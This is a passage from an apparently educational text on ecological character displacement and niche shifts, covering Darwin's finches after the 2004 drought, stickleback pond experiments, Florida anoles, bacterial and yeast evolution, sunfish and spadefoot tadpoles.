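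By then *Tribulus* seeds were hard to find. In the 1970s, observers had watched eight birds feed for 200 to 300 seconds each, and the birds had opened between 9 and 22 cases. In 2004 the Grants watched at least 90 large finches search for about as long, and none got seeds from more than two. Medium finches ate *Tribulus* about half as often as in other years. The cactus crop, the main alternative for both species, was also poor.

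Both populations collapsed. By 2005 there were 83 medium finches, the fewest since the study began, and only 13 large ones. All the dead birds the team examined had empty stomachs. Among the medium finches, selection now favored smaller beaks.

| | 1977 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain during the year | 24 mm | 25 mm |
| Large ground finches on Daphne | 2 to 14 visitors | about 150 residents |
| *Tribulus* in medium finches' meals early in the year | 17% | 8% |
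| Selection differential on beak size, males | +0.80 | −1.02 |
| Selection differential on beak size, females | +0.74 | −0.92 |
| Measured males that survived | 45% | 34% |
| Measured females that survived | 42% | 54% |

The smallest medium finches probably survived because they could feed like small ground finches, on tiny seeds that each yield little energy. Nobody saw them feeding this way during the drought, so this part of the explanation is an inference from how such birds feed at other times. The two small ground finches on the island in 2004 both survived, which fits the explanation but is very little evidence.

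The Grants detected no selection on the large finches' beaks as the birds died. The beaks of the four measured males that survived did not differ from those of the 32 that died, and only one of 38 measured females survived. So only one of the two competitors changed, while the large finches became very rare.

### From survivors to offspring

Selection changes the birds that are alive, but evolution depends on what their offspring inherit. Biologists predict the result with the breeder's equation:

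R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, and R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that is passed on genetically. If the surviving parents' beaks are one standard deviation smaller than average and heritability is 0.5, their offspring's beaks should be half a standard deviation smaller. The other half of the parents' difference came from things like diet, which the chicks don't inherit.

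For the 2004 drought, S is −0.97. This is the average of the male and female differentials, since each chick has one parent of each sex. Using the likely range of heritability, Grant and Grant predicted that beaks would shrink by between 0.66 and 1.00 standard deviations. When they measured birds from the 2005 generation in 2006, the difference was 0.70. Dividing this by 0.97 gives an apparent heritability of about 0.72.

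The result is within the predicted range but near its lower end. A separate family-based estimate puts the heritability of beak size as high as 0.89, which would imply a fall of about 0.86. The Grants thought the change was mostly genetic, with food and crowding accounting for a small part. It was still the largest evolutionary change in their 33 years of records, and it took one generation.

### The beak genes

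Ten years later, Lamichhaney and colleagues (2016) found part of the inherited difference by sequencing the DNA of 60 finches from six species of different sizes (their paper appears with teaching notes in Science in the Classroom's *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches*). One region of the genome differed most consistently between large and small species. It contains four genes, including *HMGA2*, which affects body size in mice and is associated with height in people.

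The region comes in two main versions, one common in large birds and the other in small birds. Both occur in medium ground finches. A bird with one copy of each usually has a beak of intermediate size. This region alone accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in beak size among the medium ground finches the team tested.

The researchers then looked at 71 medium finches that were alive when the drought began, of which 37 survived and 34 died. The small version made up 61 per cent of the copies in the survivors and 37 per cent in the birds that died. The selection coefficient against birds with two large copies was 0.59, meaning they were 59 per cent less likely to survive than birds with two small copies. Based on the published figures, the survival rates were about 30 per cent and 74 per cent respectively.

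Even among birds with two copies of the large-beak version, those with smaller beaks survived better. This makes it more likely that beak size itself mattered, rather than some other effect of the genes. The change in this one region explained about 30 per cent of the shift in beak size. Beak shape did not change, and neither did the frequencies of the different versions of *ALX1*, a gene that affects it.

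In *Large effect loci have a prominent role in Darwin's finch evolution*, Enbody, Sendell-Price and colleagues (2023) analysed DNA from almost 4,000 finches that the Grants' team had sampled over 25 years. They re-estimated the selection coefficient at 0.49. This is compatible with the earlier estimate, because both come from only about 70 birds and the earlier one had a standard error of about 0.15. They also found five more genomic regions with substantial effects on beak size. Combining *HMGA2* with two of these regions predicted survival better than *HMGA2* alone.

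The population could change so quickly because the genetic differences already existed. The two versions of the *HMGA2* region separated about a million years ago, near the beginning of the finches' history in the Galápagos. They also occur in the tree finches, a related group. *A supergene and genomic mosaicism are associated with phenotypic evolution in Galápagos tree finches* reports one tree finch species with only the large version, another with only the small version, and a third with both. The drought of 2004 changed the population without a new mutation, by killing more of the birds that carried one version than of those that carried the other.

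### Whether the change lasted

Beaks stayed small after 2005, unlike after the drought of 1977. In an interview published in *Revisiting Grant and Grant 2006* (Sridhar 2017), the Grants said that average beak size had not changed between 2005 and the end of their fieldwork in 2012. Both species recovered in number, the medium finches more than the large ones.

Grant and Grant (2015) also give a slightly different account, in *Introgressive hybridization and natural selection in Darwin's finches*. They report that the drought left medium finches almost indistinguishable in form from small ground finches, and that their beaks then shrank further as the two species continued to interbreed. They thought the species might merge. The two accounts differ on whether beaks stayed the same size or shrank further after the drought, but in neither did they grow back.

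Interbreeding makes it harder to attribute all of the long-term change to competition. Only about 1 to 2 per cent of medium finches breed with another species in a given season, but the genes accumulate. Enbody and colleagues found that small ground finch ancestry among Daphne's medium finches rose by 14 per cent over the study. Small ground finches seem to carry only the small version of *HMGA2*, so their genes would have helped keep beaks small even without a competitor.

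They can't account for the sudden change among the adults between 2004 and 2005, however, because no finches bred during the drought. That change came from the deaths, although earlier interbreeding may have made it larger by supplying some of the small versions that selection then favoured.

According to the Grants, the loss of the medium finches with the largest beaks also helped a new lineage, which they called the Big Birds, to flourish. The lineage began in 1981, when an unusually large finch arrived on Daphne and bred with medium finches. Two of its descendants, a brother and sister, survived the drought and bred with each other, and for the rest of the study their line bred only within itself. The Big Birds' beaks are between those of the medium and large finches in size, and in the dry season they eat large seeds, small seeds and cactus.

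### How much was due to competition

Grant and Grant based much of their argument on the contrast between the two droughts. Rainfall was almost the same in 1977 and 2004, and the same plants grew on the island, but large-beaked birds did well in the first drought and badly in the second. The obvious difference was that large ground finches had settled on the island between the two droughts.

The presence of large finches wasn't the only difference in 2004, which was also the second very dry year in a row. Medium finches alone might have used up the *Tribulus* in a drought that long, and large-beaked birds would then have lost their advantage even without a competitor. Selection had also favoured small beaks once before, after the rains of the early 1980s, when Daphne had at most 24 large finches. The Grants pointed out, however, that no unusual rain had changed the food supply just before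 2004, and that no new predator had appeared.

Seed counts would have helped to settle the question. The Grants had counted seeds in randomly chosen plots every year from 1976 to 1991, but not around the time of the drought, and they told Sridhar that they wished they had. They were confident that the counts would have shown a very steep fall. The feeding records support this, but a fall in the seed supply doesn't show which species caused it.

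A rough calculation suggests that the large finches were mostly responsible. It assumes that *Tribulus* made up the same share of each species' food as of its recorded meals, and that a large finch needs about twice as much food as a medium one. On those assumptions, the 150 large finches, which took 69 per cent of their food from *Tribulus*, ate as much of it as 207 medium finches eating nothing else. The 235 medium finches took only 8 per cent of their food from it, equivalent to 19 birds eating nothing else. Even at their usual rate of about 16 per cent, the figure would have been only 38. The large finches therefore probably ate several times as much *Tribulus* as the medium finches, although meals recorded early in one year are a crude guide to what either species ate throughout a drought.

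Competition is the best explanation for most of the sudden shift, but the shift was a single event on one island, and no one can rerun the drought without the large finches. The Grants called for replicated experiments to show beyond doubt that competition causes this kind of evolution. When Sridhar asked them a decade later, they said nobody had done such experiments in nature.

### What the shift did for coexistence

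The medium finches' average beak size fell because the birds with large beaks died and the survivors had chicks with beaks like their own. No individual bird's beak shrank. Between the start of 2004 and 2005, the medium finch population fell by about 65 per cent. There had been little gradual adjustment before then. The two species had lived together for 22 years, or roughly four finch generations, before the number of large finches and a severe drought combined to produce the change.

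It is also uncertain whether the medium finches needed smaller beaks to survive. They already ate mostly small seeds, which large finches seldom ate, so the two species' diets overlapped only partly. Nobody measured the competition coefficients before and after the drought. The smaller beaks should have reduced competition, but with only 13 large finches left, any medium finch would have faced much less competition for *Tribulus* in 2005, whatever the size of its beak.

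The smaller beaks may be a disadvantage in a future drought. In 1977 small seeds ran out, and the birds that could open *Tribulus* were most likely to survive. If that happened again, fewer medium finches could open the large seeds, and those that could would have to share them with the large finches and the Big Birds.

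## Sticklebacks, anole lizards and bacteria

Other animals and microbes allow better comparisons than the single drought on Daphne. Sticklebacks have diverged separately in several lakes, and biologists can keep them in ponds with or without a competitor. Green anole lizards live on many small islands in Florida, and a rival species has reached only some of them. Bacteria reproduce so fast that biologists can remove a competitor, let the bacteria evolve without it, and then put it back.

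### Two species in one lake

The three-spined stickleback is a fish a few centimetres long that lives in the sea and has colonised fresh water across the Northern Hemisphere. On the coast of British Columbia it lives in small lakes that formed 10,000 to 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last ice age. Most of these lakes have one species of stickleback, but a few on offshore islands have two. The benthic species is large and deep-bodied, and eats invertebrates on the plants and mud around the edge of the lake. The limnetic species is smaller and slimmer, and eats zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in open water. It also has more and longer gill rakers, the filaments that strain food from the water.

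A stickleback species that has a lake to itself is between the two in size and shape and eats both kinds of food. The differences between populations are at least partly genetic, because they persist when biologists raise the fish in a laboratory.

These differences greatly affect how well the fish feed. When Schluter confined both species to enclosures, the limnetics grew about twice as fast as the benthics in open water, while the benthics grew about twice as fast as the limnetics in the shallow, weedy margins.

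A rough calculation shows how much this might reduce niche overlap. Suppose that a fish gets two units of food an hour in its own habitat and one in the other species' habitat, and that both species divide their time equally between the two. Multiplying the two species' intakes in each habitat and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The same sum for two fish of one species is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The estimated overlap, Chesson's ρ, is the ratio of these sums, 4/5 or 0.8, so one species could still exclude the other if it were more than 1.25 times as fit. If each species instead spends nine-tenths of its time in its own habitat, the overlap drops to about 0.11. On these figures, the change in body shape reduces competition mainly by making it worthwhile for each species to stay in its own habitat, and its direct effect is small.

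The pairs seem to have evolved more than once. If a single pair had arisen and spread from lake to lake, the limnetics in different lakes should be one another's closest relatives. Genetic studies found that they are not, and the same is true of the benthics. Limnetics and benthics in the same lake still interbreed occasionally, which could make them look more closely related than they are. But *Genetics of adaptation* also describes the pairs as having evolved independently several times within the last 12,000 years, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

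Each pair probably descends from two separate invasions from the sea. The first colonists would have evolved into an intermediate form, like the sticklebacks that live without a competing species today, before the second group arrived. Marine sticklebacks eat zooplankton, so the newcomers probably already differed somewhat from the residents. Schluter thinks that living together then increased this difference. If so, the sticklebacks started with a difference that identical competitors would lack, and it may have kept one species from excluding the other during the first generations.

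### The pond experiments

When Schluter and McPhail assessed the sticklebacks in 1992, they still lacked evidence that similar fish competed. By then the University of British Columbia had ponds where researchers could look for it. Each was 23 metres square and 3 metres deep in the middle, and Schluter's team had stocked them with plants and invertebrates from one of the two-species lakes. For an experiment, the team divided a pond with a plastic sheet and treated each half differently.

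In 1993 Schluter tested whether adding a competitor favours the fish that are least like it. He put 1,800 young fish of an intermediate, solitary species into each half of two ponds, and added 1,200 limnetics to one half of each pond. Fish at the extremes are rare in a natural population, so he had bred some of the intermediate fish with benthics and some with limnetics to produce a population that ranged from benthic-like to limnetic-like.

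In the halves without limnetics, all the intermediate fish grew about equally well. Judging by the published slopes, the average limnetic-like fish grew at most 1 per cent less than the average benthic-like fish. In the halves with limnetics, it grew about 4 per cent less in one pond and 8 per cent less in the other. The limnetics hardly affected the fish most different from them.

Stomach contents supported competition for food as the explanation, because the fish that suffered most were those whose diet was most like that of the newly added limnetics. Plankton made up 99 per cent of the limnetics' diet. Among intermediate fish kept without limnetics, it made up 71 to 95 per cent of the diet of limnetic-like fish, depending on the pond, and 58 to 63 per cent of the diet of benthic-like fish.

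Schluter estimated that this selection could produce the whole difference between limnetics and benthics in about 500 generations, if growth translated directly into reproductive success and the weaker of the two effects continued unchanged. At one generation a year, that is about a twentieth of the age of the lakes. The real process was probably slower, because selection should weaken as the fish diverge and compete less.

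One weakness of the experiment was that the halves with limnetics also contained more fish, and crowding by any species might have harmed limnetic-like fish more than the others. In an experiment published in 2003, Schluter therefore kept the total number of fish the same and changed only the competitor. Intermediate fish shared one half of a pond with limnetics and the other half with benthics. In each half, the intermediate fish that most resembled the competitor did worst. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because how well a form does depends on which other forms are common. The theory of character displacement requires it, since each species must keep responding as the other evolves. Neither half was free of competitors, so the experiment can't show which of the two species had the greater effect.

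Both experiments show that a competitor can push a similar species away from it, but not that moving away reduces competition. Pritchard and Schluter (2001) tested whether it does in *Declining interspecific competition during character displacement*, by recreating an early and a late stage of the process. They used marine sticklebacks as the plankton-eating newcomers. In one treatment, the marine fish lived with a solitary, intermediate species, which stood in for the residents before they diverged, and in the other with benthics, which stood in for the residents afterwards.

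The marine fish grew faster and had more specialised diets with the benthics, which suggests competition had weakened as the residents diverged. The paper's subtitle, *Summoning the ghost of competition past*, refers to Connell's objection. Pritchard and Schluter could test for past competition because fish resembling the ancestors were still available. But solitary sticklebacks have also evolved since the ice age, so they are only approximate stand-ins for the fish the second colonists met.

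All three experiments lasted only 7 to 12 weeks, within a single stickleback generation, and used growth as a substitute for reproductive success. Growth is a reasonable substitute, since larger sticklebacks survive the winter better, breed earlier and lay more eggs, but it is incomplete. In one of the 1993 ponds, limnetic-like fish tended to survive less well, but there was no clear effect on survival overall.

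The experiments therefore measured selection, the S in the breeder's equation, not the resulting evolution. They also ended long before one species could have driven out the other. The link between competition and divergence is well supported, but no pond experiment has shown that sticklebacks persist if they diverge and die out if they don't.

A more recent experiment also suggests that two forms won't always have matching advantages. In *Aquatic vegetation promotes prey diversity but not the diversification of predator phenotypes*, Best, Svitok and colleagues (2026) studied sticklebacks from a Swiss lake and a nearby stream, whose populations have diverged in less than 200 years. They set up fifty 1,000-litre outdoor tanks, half with water plants and half with almost none, and stocked them with no fish, 30 fish or 60 fish. Lake fish are better at catching zooplankton, and stream fish more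 readily attack insect larvae on the bottom, so the researchers expected that plants might favour the stream fish.

The plants increased the number of invertebrate species and their total weight, and fish in tanks with plants were in better condition. But how well stream fish did compared with lake fish depended only on how crowded the tanks were, not on the plants. Overall, the stream fish survived better and were in better condition, so it was not simply that each form did better in its own habitat.

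One possible reason is that zooplankton had fallen to low densities by the end of the experiment, so the lake fish had little of the food they catch best. Specialising in a different food reduces competition only while there is enough of that food to live on.

### The role of predators

A stickleback that changes its diet also changes the predators it meets. In open water, the main dangers are cutthroat trout and diving birds such as loons, which swallow sticklebacks whole. Bony plates and spines make a fish harder to swallow. In the weeds, dragonfly nymphs and other insects seize young sticklebacks and chew them or suck them dry. Armour may not help there and might even give the insects something to grip. It also takes resources to grow, and benthics have less of it than limnetics.

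Competition for food may have separated the species first, and their armour may have changed later because they lived in different places. If so, predators affected how the fish look but did little to cause the divergence. Alternatively, predators may have helped to cause it from the start. Schluter regards the question as open, but two findings support a larger role for predators.

Solitary sticklebacks have as much armour as limnetics, although they use the habitats of both limnetics and benthics and might be expected to have an intermediate amount. Vamosi and Schluter (2004), in *Character shifts in the defensive armor of sympatric sticklebacks*, found that almost all the change in paired species had happened in the benthics, which had lost armour. Limnetics may attract most of the trout and birds, so that benthics living alongside them need less protection. This explanation assumes that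 lakes with one and two species otherwise have similar predators and parasites, which nobody has confirmed.

Rundle, Vamosi and Schluter (2003), in *Experimental test of predation's effect on divergent selection during character displacement*, again placed intermediate sticklebacks in ponds with different competitors. They reduced the number of insect predators in some ponds by trapping and netting them, and added trout and more predatory insects to others. As expected, more sticklebacks died in the ponds with added predators and the survivors competed less, but selection for divergence was stronger.

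This can happen because selection depends on how much a fish gains by being different from its competitors, and that gain can increase even as competition weakens. Suppose that in a pond with few predators, a competitor reduces the growth of the fish most similar to it by 10 per cent and that of the least similar fish by 8 per cent, so being different gains a fish only 2 percentage points. In a pond with many predators and fewer fish, the reductions might be 6 per cent and 1 per cent. Competition is weaker for every fish, but being different now gains it 5 points. These numbers are invented, but Rundle and colleagues found this kind of pattern. A possible reason is that fish in a crowded pond have to eat whatever they can find, while those in a less crowded one can keep to the foods that suit them best.

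The strength of competition is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it favours divergence. Competition probably started the split between benthic and limnetic sticklebacks, or at least promoted it, but the two forms also differ today because predators hunt them in different places.

A niche shift can put a species in more danger. *Species divergence under competition and shared predation* (2023) compares sticklebacks that live with prickly sculpin, a competing fish, with sticklebacks that live without them. Trout hunt in all the lakes. Where sticklebacks and sculpin lived together, their diets, habitats and feeding structures had diverged. Most of the change was in the sticklebacks, just as one competitor did most of the evolving among the finches on Daphne. In the shared lakes, the sticklebacks also had stronger defences against predators, and the sculpin had weaker ones. According to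 the study, the sticklebacks' new way of life exposed them more to trout and indirectly made the sculpin safer. The sticklebacks may have escaped competition for food only by becoming more likely to be eaten.

Hybrids of benthics and limnetics have intermediate bodies, and they grow more slowly than limnetics in open water and more slowly than benthics near the shore. An intermediate body works well enough for sticklebacks that are the only kind in their lake, but it is a handicap where specialists already use both habitats.

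### Green anoles and brown anoles

The stickleback ponds showed selection but not evolution. On small islands in Florida, biologists recorded evolution after a competitor arrived, and they could compare more than one island.

Anoles are small lizards whose sticky toepads help them climb. Anole Annals' *Rapid Evolution in Anolis carolinensis Following the Invasion of Anolis sagrei* (2014) notes that the bodies of Caribbean anoles closely match the places where they live, and that biologists have long suspected competition as a cause. The green anole, *Anolis carolinensis*, is native to the south-eastern United States, where it lived without other anoles for most of its history. The brown anole, *A. sagrei*, comes from Cuba and the Bahamas, and the pet trade helped it spread in Florida. Brown anoles usually live on the ground and low on tree trunks.

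Stuart, Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid evolution of a native species following invasion by a congener*, studied islands made of dredged sediment. In 1995 Todd Campbell had released brown anoles on three islands where only green anoles lived, and left three similar islands as controls. Within months, the green anoles on the islands with brown anoles were perching higher. In 2010 the team compared green anoles on six islands that brown anoles had invaded with green anoles on five uninvaded islands.

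On the invaded islands, the green anoles perched higher and had larger toepads with more lamellae, the scales that give the pads their grip. The toepads differed by only a few per cent, but the differences had evolved in just 15 years, or about 20 lizard generations, according to The Scientist's *Rapid Evolution in Real Time*.

If climbing on thin branches makes a young lizard's toepads grow, the move to higher perches could have changed the toepads without any evolution. To check, the researchers caught egg-carrying females from both kinds of island and raised their young in identical conditions, which is called a common-garden test. The young from invaded islands still had better-developed toepads, so the difference was probably inherited.

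The team also considered whether ecological sorting, chance or differences between the islands could explain the larger toepads, and whether lizards with large toepads had been more likely to move to invaded islands. In a passage quoted on the University of Waikato's biology blog, the team concluded that the evidence did not support any of these explanations or the one based on growth.

The brown anoles therefore very likely caused the change, but not necessarily by eating the green anoles' food. Stuart and colleagues refer more generally to "negative interactions" between the species. In a report on Sciworthy, Stuart points out that adults of both species eat the other's hatchlings. A young green anole may need to get up into the trees quickly to avoid being eaten, and larger toepads might help it do so. To separate the effects of predation and competition, researchers would need to know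 how much food and how many young the green anoles lost to the brown ones.

The green anoles moved to higher perches within months, while their larger toepads evolved over 15 years. The larger toepads may therefore have helped them live in their new habitat without having caused the move. We can't tell from the islands whether green anoles would have died out if they had kept their old toepads.

### Bacteria and yeast

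Biologists can choose the food in a laboratory flask, exclude predators and repeat the experiment. In *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement*, Tyerman, Bertrand and colleagues (2008) worked with populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, that had already evolved into different ecotypes, which are genetically distinct forms with their own ways of life. These ecotypes fed on different sources of carbon.

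If competition was keeping the ecotypes different, they should become more alike without it. The researchers relaxed the competition by letting the ecotypes evolve separately, and the ecotypes converged. They diverged again when the researchers brought them back together. The flask experiment provides evidence that was missing for the finches, because the researchers could change the competition while holding other conditions steady.

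The experiment shows that competition alone can cause character displacement, but not that it usually does so in nature. The ecotypes had diverged before the experiment began, so they already had a second food they could live on. They also belonged to one species, and their very large populations gave selection far more variation to act on than a few hundred finches would.

Bacteria can also evolve to refill an empty niche. In a long-running experiment with *E. coli*, one population split after about 6,500 generations into two ecotypes, called *L* and *S* after the large and small colonies they form. The flasks contain glucose, and bacteria growing quickly on it release acetate as waste. *S* is good at using this acetate and at surviving after the glucose runs out. *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* describes growing *S* without *L* in twelve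 separate cultures, each started from the same *S* strain. After nine days, or about 60 generations, two of the cultures contained both large and small colonies.

The researchers sequenced parts of the DNA to make sure that *L* had not contaminated the cultures. *S* had very quickly produced a new ecotype where its partner was missing. The other ten cultures showed no such split in that time, even though they had the same ancestor, food and conditions.

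Competing animals don't always diverge in the laboratory either. Bean beetles lay their eggs on beans, and the larvae compete for the food inside. *Experimental evolution of competing bean beetle species reveals long‐term reversals* describes populations that evolved with a competing species but showed no consistent character displacement. Some early changes later reversed. In a shorter experiment, they might have looked like the start of a lasting divergence, which is a reason to be careful about extending results such as those from the stickleback ponds.

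Few of these studies directly test whether evolution helps competitors coexist. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* comes closer. It describes an experiment in which researchers grew *E. coli* and baker's yeast together for 4,000 generations. The pairs evolved so that they quickly settled into a stable mixture, even when one species started much rarer than the other. This resembles Chesson's test of coexistence, in which each species must recover from low numbers. Coexistence broke down when the researchers paired an evolved strain of either species with the other's unevolved ancestor, so both species had to evolve to coexist stably.

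The two species may not have diverged in what they ate. They could instead have become more tolerant of each other's waste or come to depend on it. The yeast also declined relative to the bacterium, even though the two coexisted. Yeast made up roughly half of the cells in mixtures of the two ancestors, but only 5 to 15 per cent after 4,000 generations. Its share of the living matter was higher, because a yeast cell is many times larger than a bacterium, but that share had still fallen.

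## Niche shifts by behaviour and flexible development

The green anoles in Florida moved to higher perches within months, long before their toepads had changed. Many animals can leave a contested niche without genetic change. Some change their behaviour, which may take minutes or days, as when a fish swims elsewhere after finding little food left in the weeds. Others develop differently, which takes longer because they have to grow a different jaw or gut. Both are forms of phenotypic plasticity.

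In these shifts, individuals themselves change, and many can do so at once. In character displacement, the population changes through selection. On Daphne, the average beak became smaller because birds with large beaks died and the survivors bred. Flexible shifts can also be reversed. A fish can return to the weeds on the day its competitor leaves. An animal may be stuck with the jaw it has grown, but its offspring can grow a different one.

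### Sunfish in ponds

In the classic experiment, reported in 1976, the ecologists Earl Werner and Donald Hall stocked ponds with three species of sunfish, a family of North American freshwater fish. Some ponds held bluegill, pumpkinseed or green sunfish alone, and others held all three. When each species was alone, it fed heavily on invertebrates living among the water plants. When the three were together, the green sunfish stayed among the plants, the bluegill moved into open water and ate zooplankton, and the pumpkinseed took more of its food from the mud at the bottom. Their realised niches therefore overlapped much less than their fundamental niches.

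As a result of the move, the fish grew more slowly together than they had alone. Werner and Hall (1977), in *Competition and Habitat Shift in Two Sunfishes (Centrarchidae)*, describe the bluegill's open-water prey as smaller and less preferred than the prey it had eaten among the plants.

*Foraging Efficiency and Habitat Switching in Competing Sunfishes* (Werner and Hall, 1979) helps explain why the green sunfish stayed among the plants. All three species preferred the plants when they had no competitors, but they differed in how efficiently they fed there and on the bottom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pumpkinseed and a green sunfish both get 10 units of food an hour among uncrowded plants, while on the bottom the pumpkinseed gets 6 and the green sunfish only 3. As the fish eat down the prey among the plants, both get less there. Once the yield falls below 6, the pumpkinseed does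 better on the bottom and leaves, which relieves the crowding. The green sunfish would leave only if the yield fell below 3. Species with the same favourite habitat can separate in this way without either recognising the other as a rival.

A change of diet can also change the body. Pumpkinseeds crush snails with jaws in their throats, and these jaws differ between lakes with many snails and lakes with few. To find out why, Mittelbach (1999) bred fish from the two populations that differed most and raised the young in similar conditions. In the laboratory, some ate only soft prey and others ate snails as well. These fish, and others in experimental ponds, showed that the difference came from plasticity. The study didn't include a competitor, but one that ate most of the snails could presumably change the jaws in the same way.

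### Crowded sticklebacks

Members of the same species also compete, and they don't all respond alike. Svanbäck and Bolnick (2006), in *Intraspecific competition drives increased resource use diversity within a natural population*, tested this with three-spined sticklebacks in Blackwater Lake, British Columbia. They built five pairs of nine-square-metre net enclosures and put 30 fish in one enclosure of each pair and 90 in the other. After 14 days, the fish's stomach contents showed that the crowded populations had eaten a wider range of prey, although the average individual's diet was no broader.

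In *Network analysis reveals contrasting effects of intraspecific competition*, Araújo, Guimarães and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the data to see how both could be true. They sorted the fish in each enclosure into groups with similar diets. The uncrowded enclosures averaged 2.2 groups, usually one that ate invertebrates typical of the lake's edge and one that ate water fleas from open water. The crowded enclosures averaged 4.4. The extra groups ate midge larvae, bottom-living water fleas or larger open-water invertebrates, which few fish ate where there was less competition.

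Slender fish with pointed snouts tended to feed on open-water prey, while deeper-bodied fish with blunt snouts tended to eat invertebrates of the lake's edge. The range of body forms was much the same in crowded and uncrowded enclosures, so the fish had changed their behaviour rather than their bodies.

The fish that switched also largely gave up their old prey, even though others in the same enclosure were still eating it. This is surprising, because a hungry animal should add poorer foods to its diet without refusing better ones. Araújo and colleagues suggest that the fish could not stay skilled at catching both the old prey and the new. Perch, for example, get better at catching midge larvae with practice, but they improve less if they also have to deal with another kind of prey.

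Crowding doesn't always broaden a population's diet, however. Jones and Post (2016), in *Does intraspecific competition promote variation?*, searched more than 1,500 studies and found ten on fish with the data they needed. Diets became broader with crowding in five and narrower in the other five. They measured the breadth of a diet with a standard index:

B = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each p is the share of the diet that comes from one kind of food. A population that eats only its favourite food has a breadth of 1. If crowding makes it take half its food from a second kind, the breadth rises to 2. But if the favourite food then becomes so scarce that it supplies only a tenth of the diet, the breadth falls to 1 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2. Jones and Post's results fit this pattern, since diets tended to narrow in fish that depleted their prey most heavily. Ten studies are few, but the result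 makes it risky to assume that competitors will spread out over more foods, because they may all end up eating whatever is left.

The effects of competition from other species are no more predictable. *Ecological release* happens when a competitor disappears and a population spreads into the niche that competitor had used. In the experiment in *Ecological release from interspecific competition leads to decoupled changes*, relief from competition with trout widened the sticklebacks' diet by 10 per cent. The fish ate the same kinds of prey, but in more even proportions. Relief from competition with sculpin had no significant effect on diet breadth.

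### Spadefoot toad tadpoles

Sunfish are a fairly clear case of flexible change, and sticklebacks are a fairly clear case of evolution. Spadefoot toads are harder to classify because their tadpoles show both.

The plains spadefoot, *Spea bombifrons*, and the New Mexico spadefoot, *S. multiplicata*, share ponds in the south-western United States. Their tadpoles all hatch as small-headed omnivores that feed mostly on detritus, the decaying matter in the pond. A tadpole that eats fairy shrimp early in life may turn into a carnivore that specialises in shrimp and has a large head and powerful jaw muscles. Plains tadpoles are better at catching shrimp, and New Mexico tadpoles at feeding on detritus. Where the two species live together, the plains spadefoot produces mostly carnivores and the New Mexico spadefoot mostly omnivores.

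Pfennig and Murphy (2002), in *How fluctuating competition and phenotypic plasticity mediate species divergence*, measured 398 tadpoles from ten ponds in Arizona. Five ponds held both plains and New Mexico spadefoots, and five held only New Mexico spadefoots. The more plains spadefoot tadpoles a pond held, the more omnivore-like its New Mexico spadefoot tadpoles were.

To test whether the competitor caused this, the researchers put four tadpoles in each of 50 tanks and varied how many belonged to each species. When more of their companions were of the other species, New Mexico tadpoles had smaller jaw muscles and grew less, while plains tadpoles had larger jaw muscles and grew more. The experiment lasted only two weeks, so neither species could have evolved.

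A tadpole might respond to chemicals its rivals release into the water, or simply to having fewer shrimp. To find out which, Pfennig and Murphy kept New Mexico tadpoles behind a mesh that let water through but not shrimp or other tadpoles. Their neighbours were either plains tadpoles or their own species, and they got either about 200 shrimp a day or about 40. The tadpoles with more shrimp grew larger jaw muscles, but the species on the other side of the mesh made no detectable difference. With only 28 tanks, the experiment could have missed a small effect of chemicals, but food was clearly enough to produce the response. Plains tadpoles therefore eat the shrimp that would otherwise have triggered their rivals to become carnivores.

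Plasticity could explain all of this, but Pfennig and Murphy also found differences between tadpoles raised in the same conditions. They gave unlimited shrimp to 2,056 New Mexico tadpoles from 58 families. Tadpoles from lower ponds, where plains spadefoots are more common, were less likely to become carnivores, and some families from those ponds produced none. Populations only a few kilometres apart also differed.

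Pfennig and Murphy concluded that the populations had diverged genetically, which is plausible but not certain. The parents came from wild ponds, and a mother's condition can affect her young through what she puts into her eggs. Robinson and Pfennig (2013), in *Inducible competitors and adaptive diversification*, note that competition can trigger these maternal effects and that they can persist across generations. Raising a second generation in the laboratory would help distinguish maternal effects from genetic differences.

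### How a flexible response evolves

Plasticity can itself evolve, because genes influence how an animal responds to its surroundings. Suppose one family of New Mexico tadpoles turns carnivorous after eating 10 shrimp and another only after eating 20. In a pond without plains tadpoles, each New Mexico tadpole catches 30 shrimp, so both families become carnivores. In a pond with plains tadpoles, each catches 15. The first family still becomes carnivorous and has to compete for the few remaining shrimp with the plains tadpoles, which are better carnivores. The second family stays omnivorous and does better than the first. After some generations, most New Mexico tadpoles in the shared pond will need at least 20 shrimp to become carnivorous.

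The tadpoles in this invented example are still flexible, but their flexibility has evolved. If biologists gave tadpoles from both ponds 15 shrimp each, more of those from the shared pond would remain omnivores. A single tadpole's change of form is a niche shift, while the inherited change in how readily tadpoles respond is character displacement, even by the strict rule that the difference must be partly genetic. Pfennig and Murphy proposed using the term more broadly, with "facultative character displacement" for flexible responses and "canalized character displacement" for those that have become fixed.

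The number of shrimp needed to produce a carnivore could eventually rise so high that no tadpole ever reached it. Biologists call this loss of flexibility genetic assimilation. It can happen because, when nearly every tadpole is an omnivore, selection improves the omnivores but has little effect on the genes needed to make a carnivore, which can then decay through mutation or chance. A fixed response may also be safer when the competitor is always present, because a flexible tadpole that found many shrimp early on could develop into the wrong form.

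The families that produced no carnivores may have reached or nearly reached this stage. They would be well suited to a pond full of plains spadefoots, but if the plains spadefoots disappeared, these families might be unable to take advantage of the shrimp.

### New forms and existing ones

When a population evolves away from a competitor, a form it already had may become more common, or a new one may arise. Rice and Pfennig call the first route sorting of pre-existing variation. Unlike ecological sorting, it takes place within one species. The shift on Daphne after the 2004 drought was largely of this kind, since both versions of the *HMGA2* region were already common among the medium finches. The second route is slower because mutation or new combinations of genes must first supply the variation.

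Rice and Pfennig looked for signs of each by checking whether populations living with a competitor fell within the range found where the species lived alone. In the mud snails of the Limfjord in Denmark, *Hydrobia ventrosa* showed no clearly new shell lengths where it lived with *H. ulvae*, but seven of the 15 shared populations of *H. ulvae* had average shells longer than its usual range elsewhere. The two species met after 1825, so this all happened within 175 generations.

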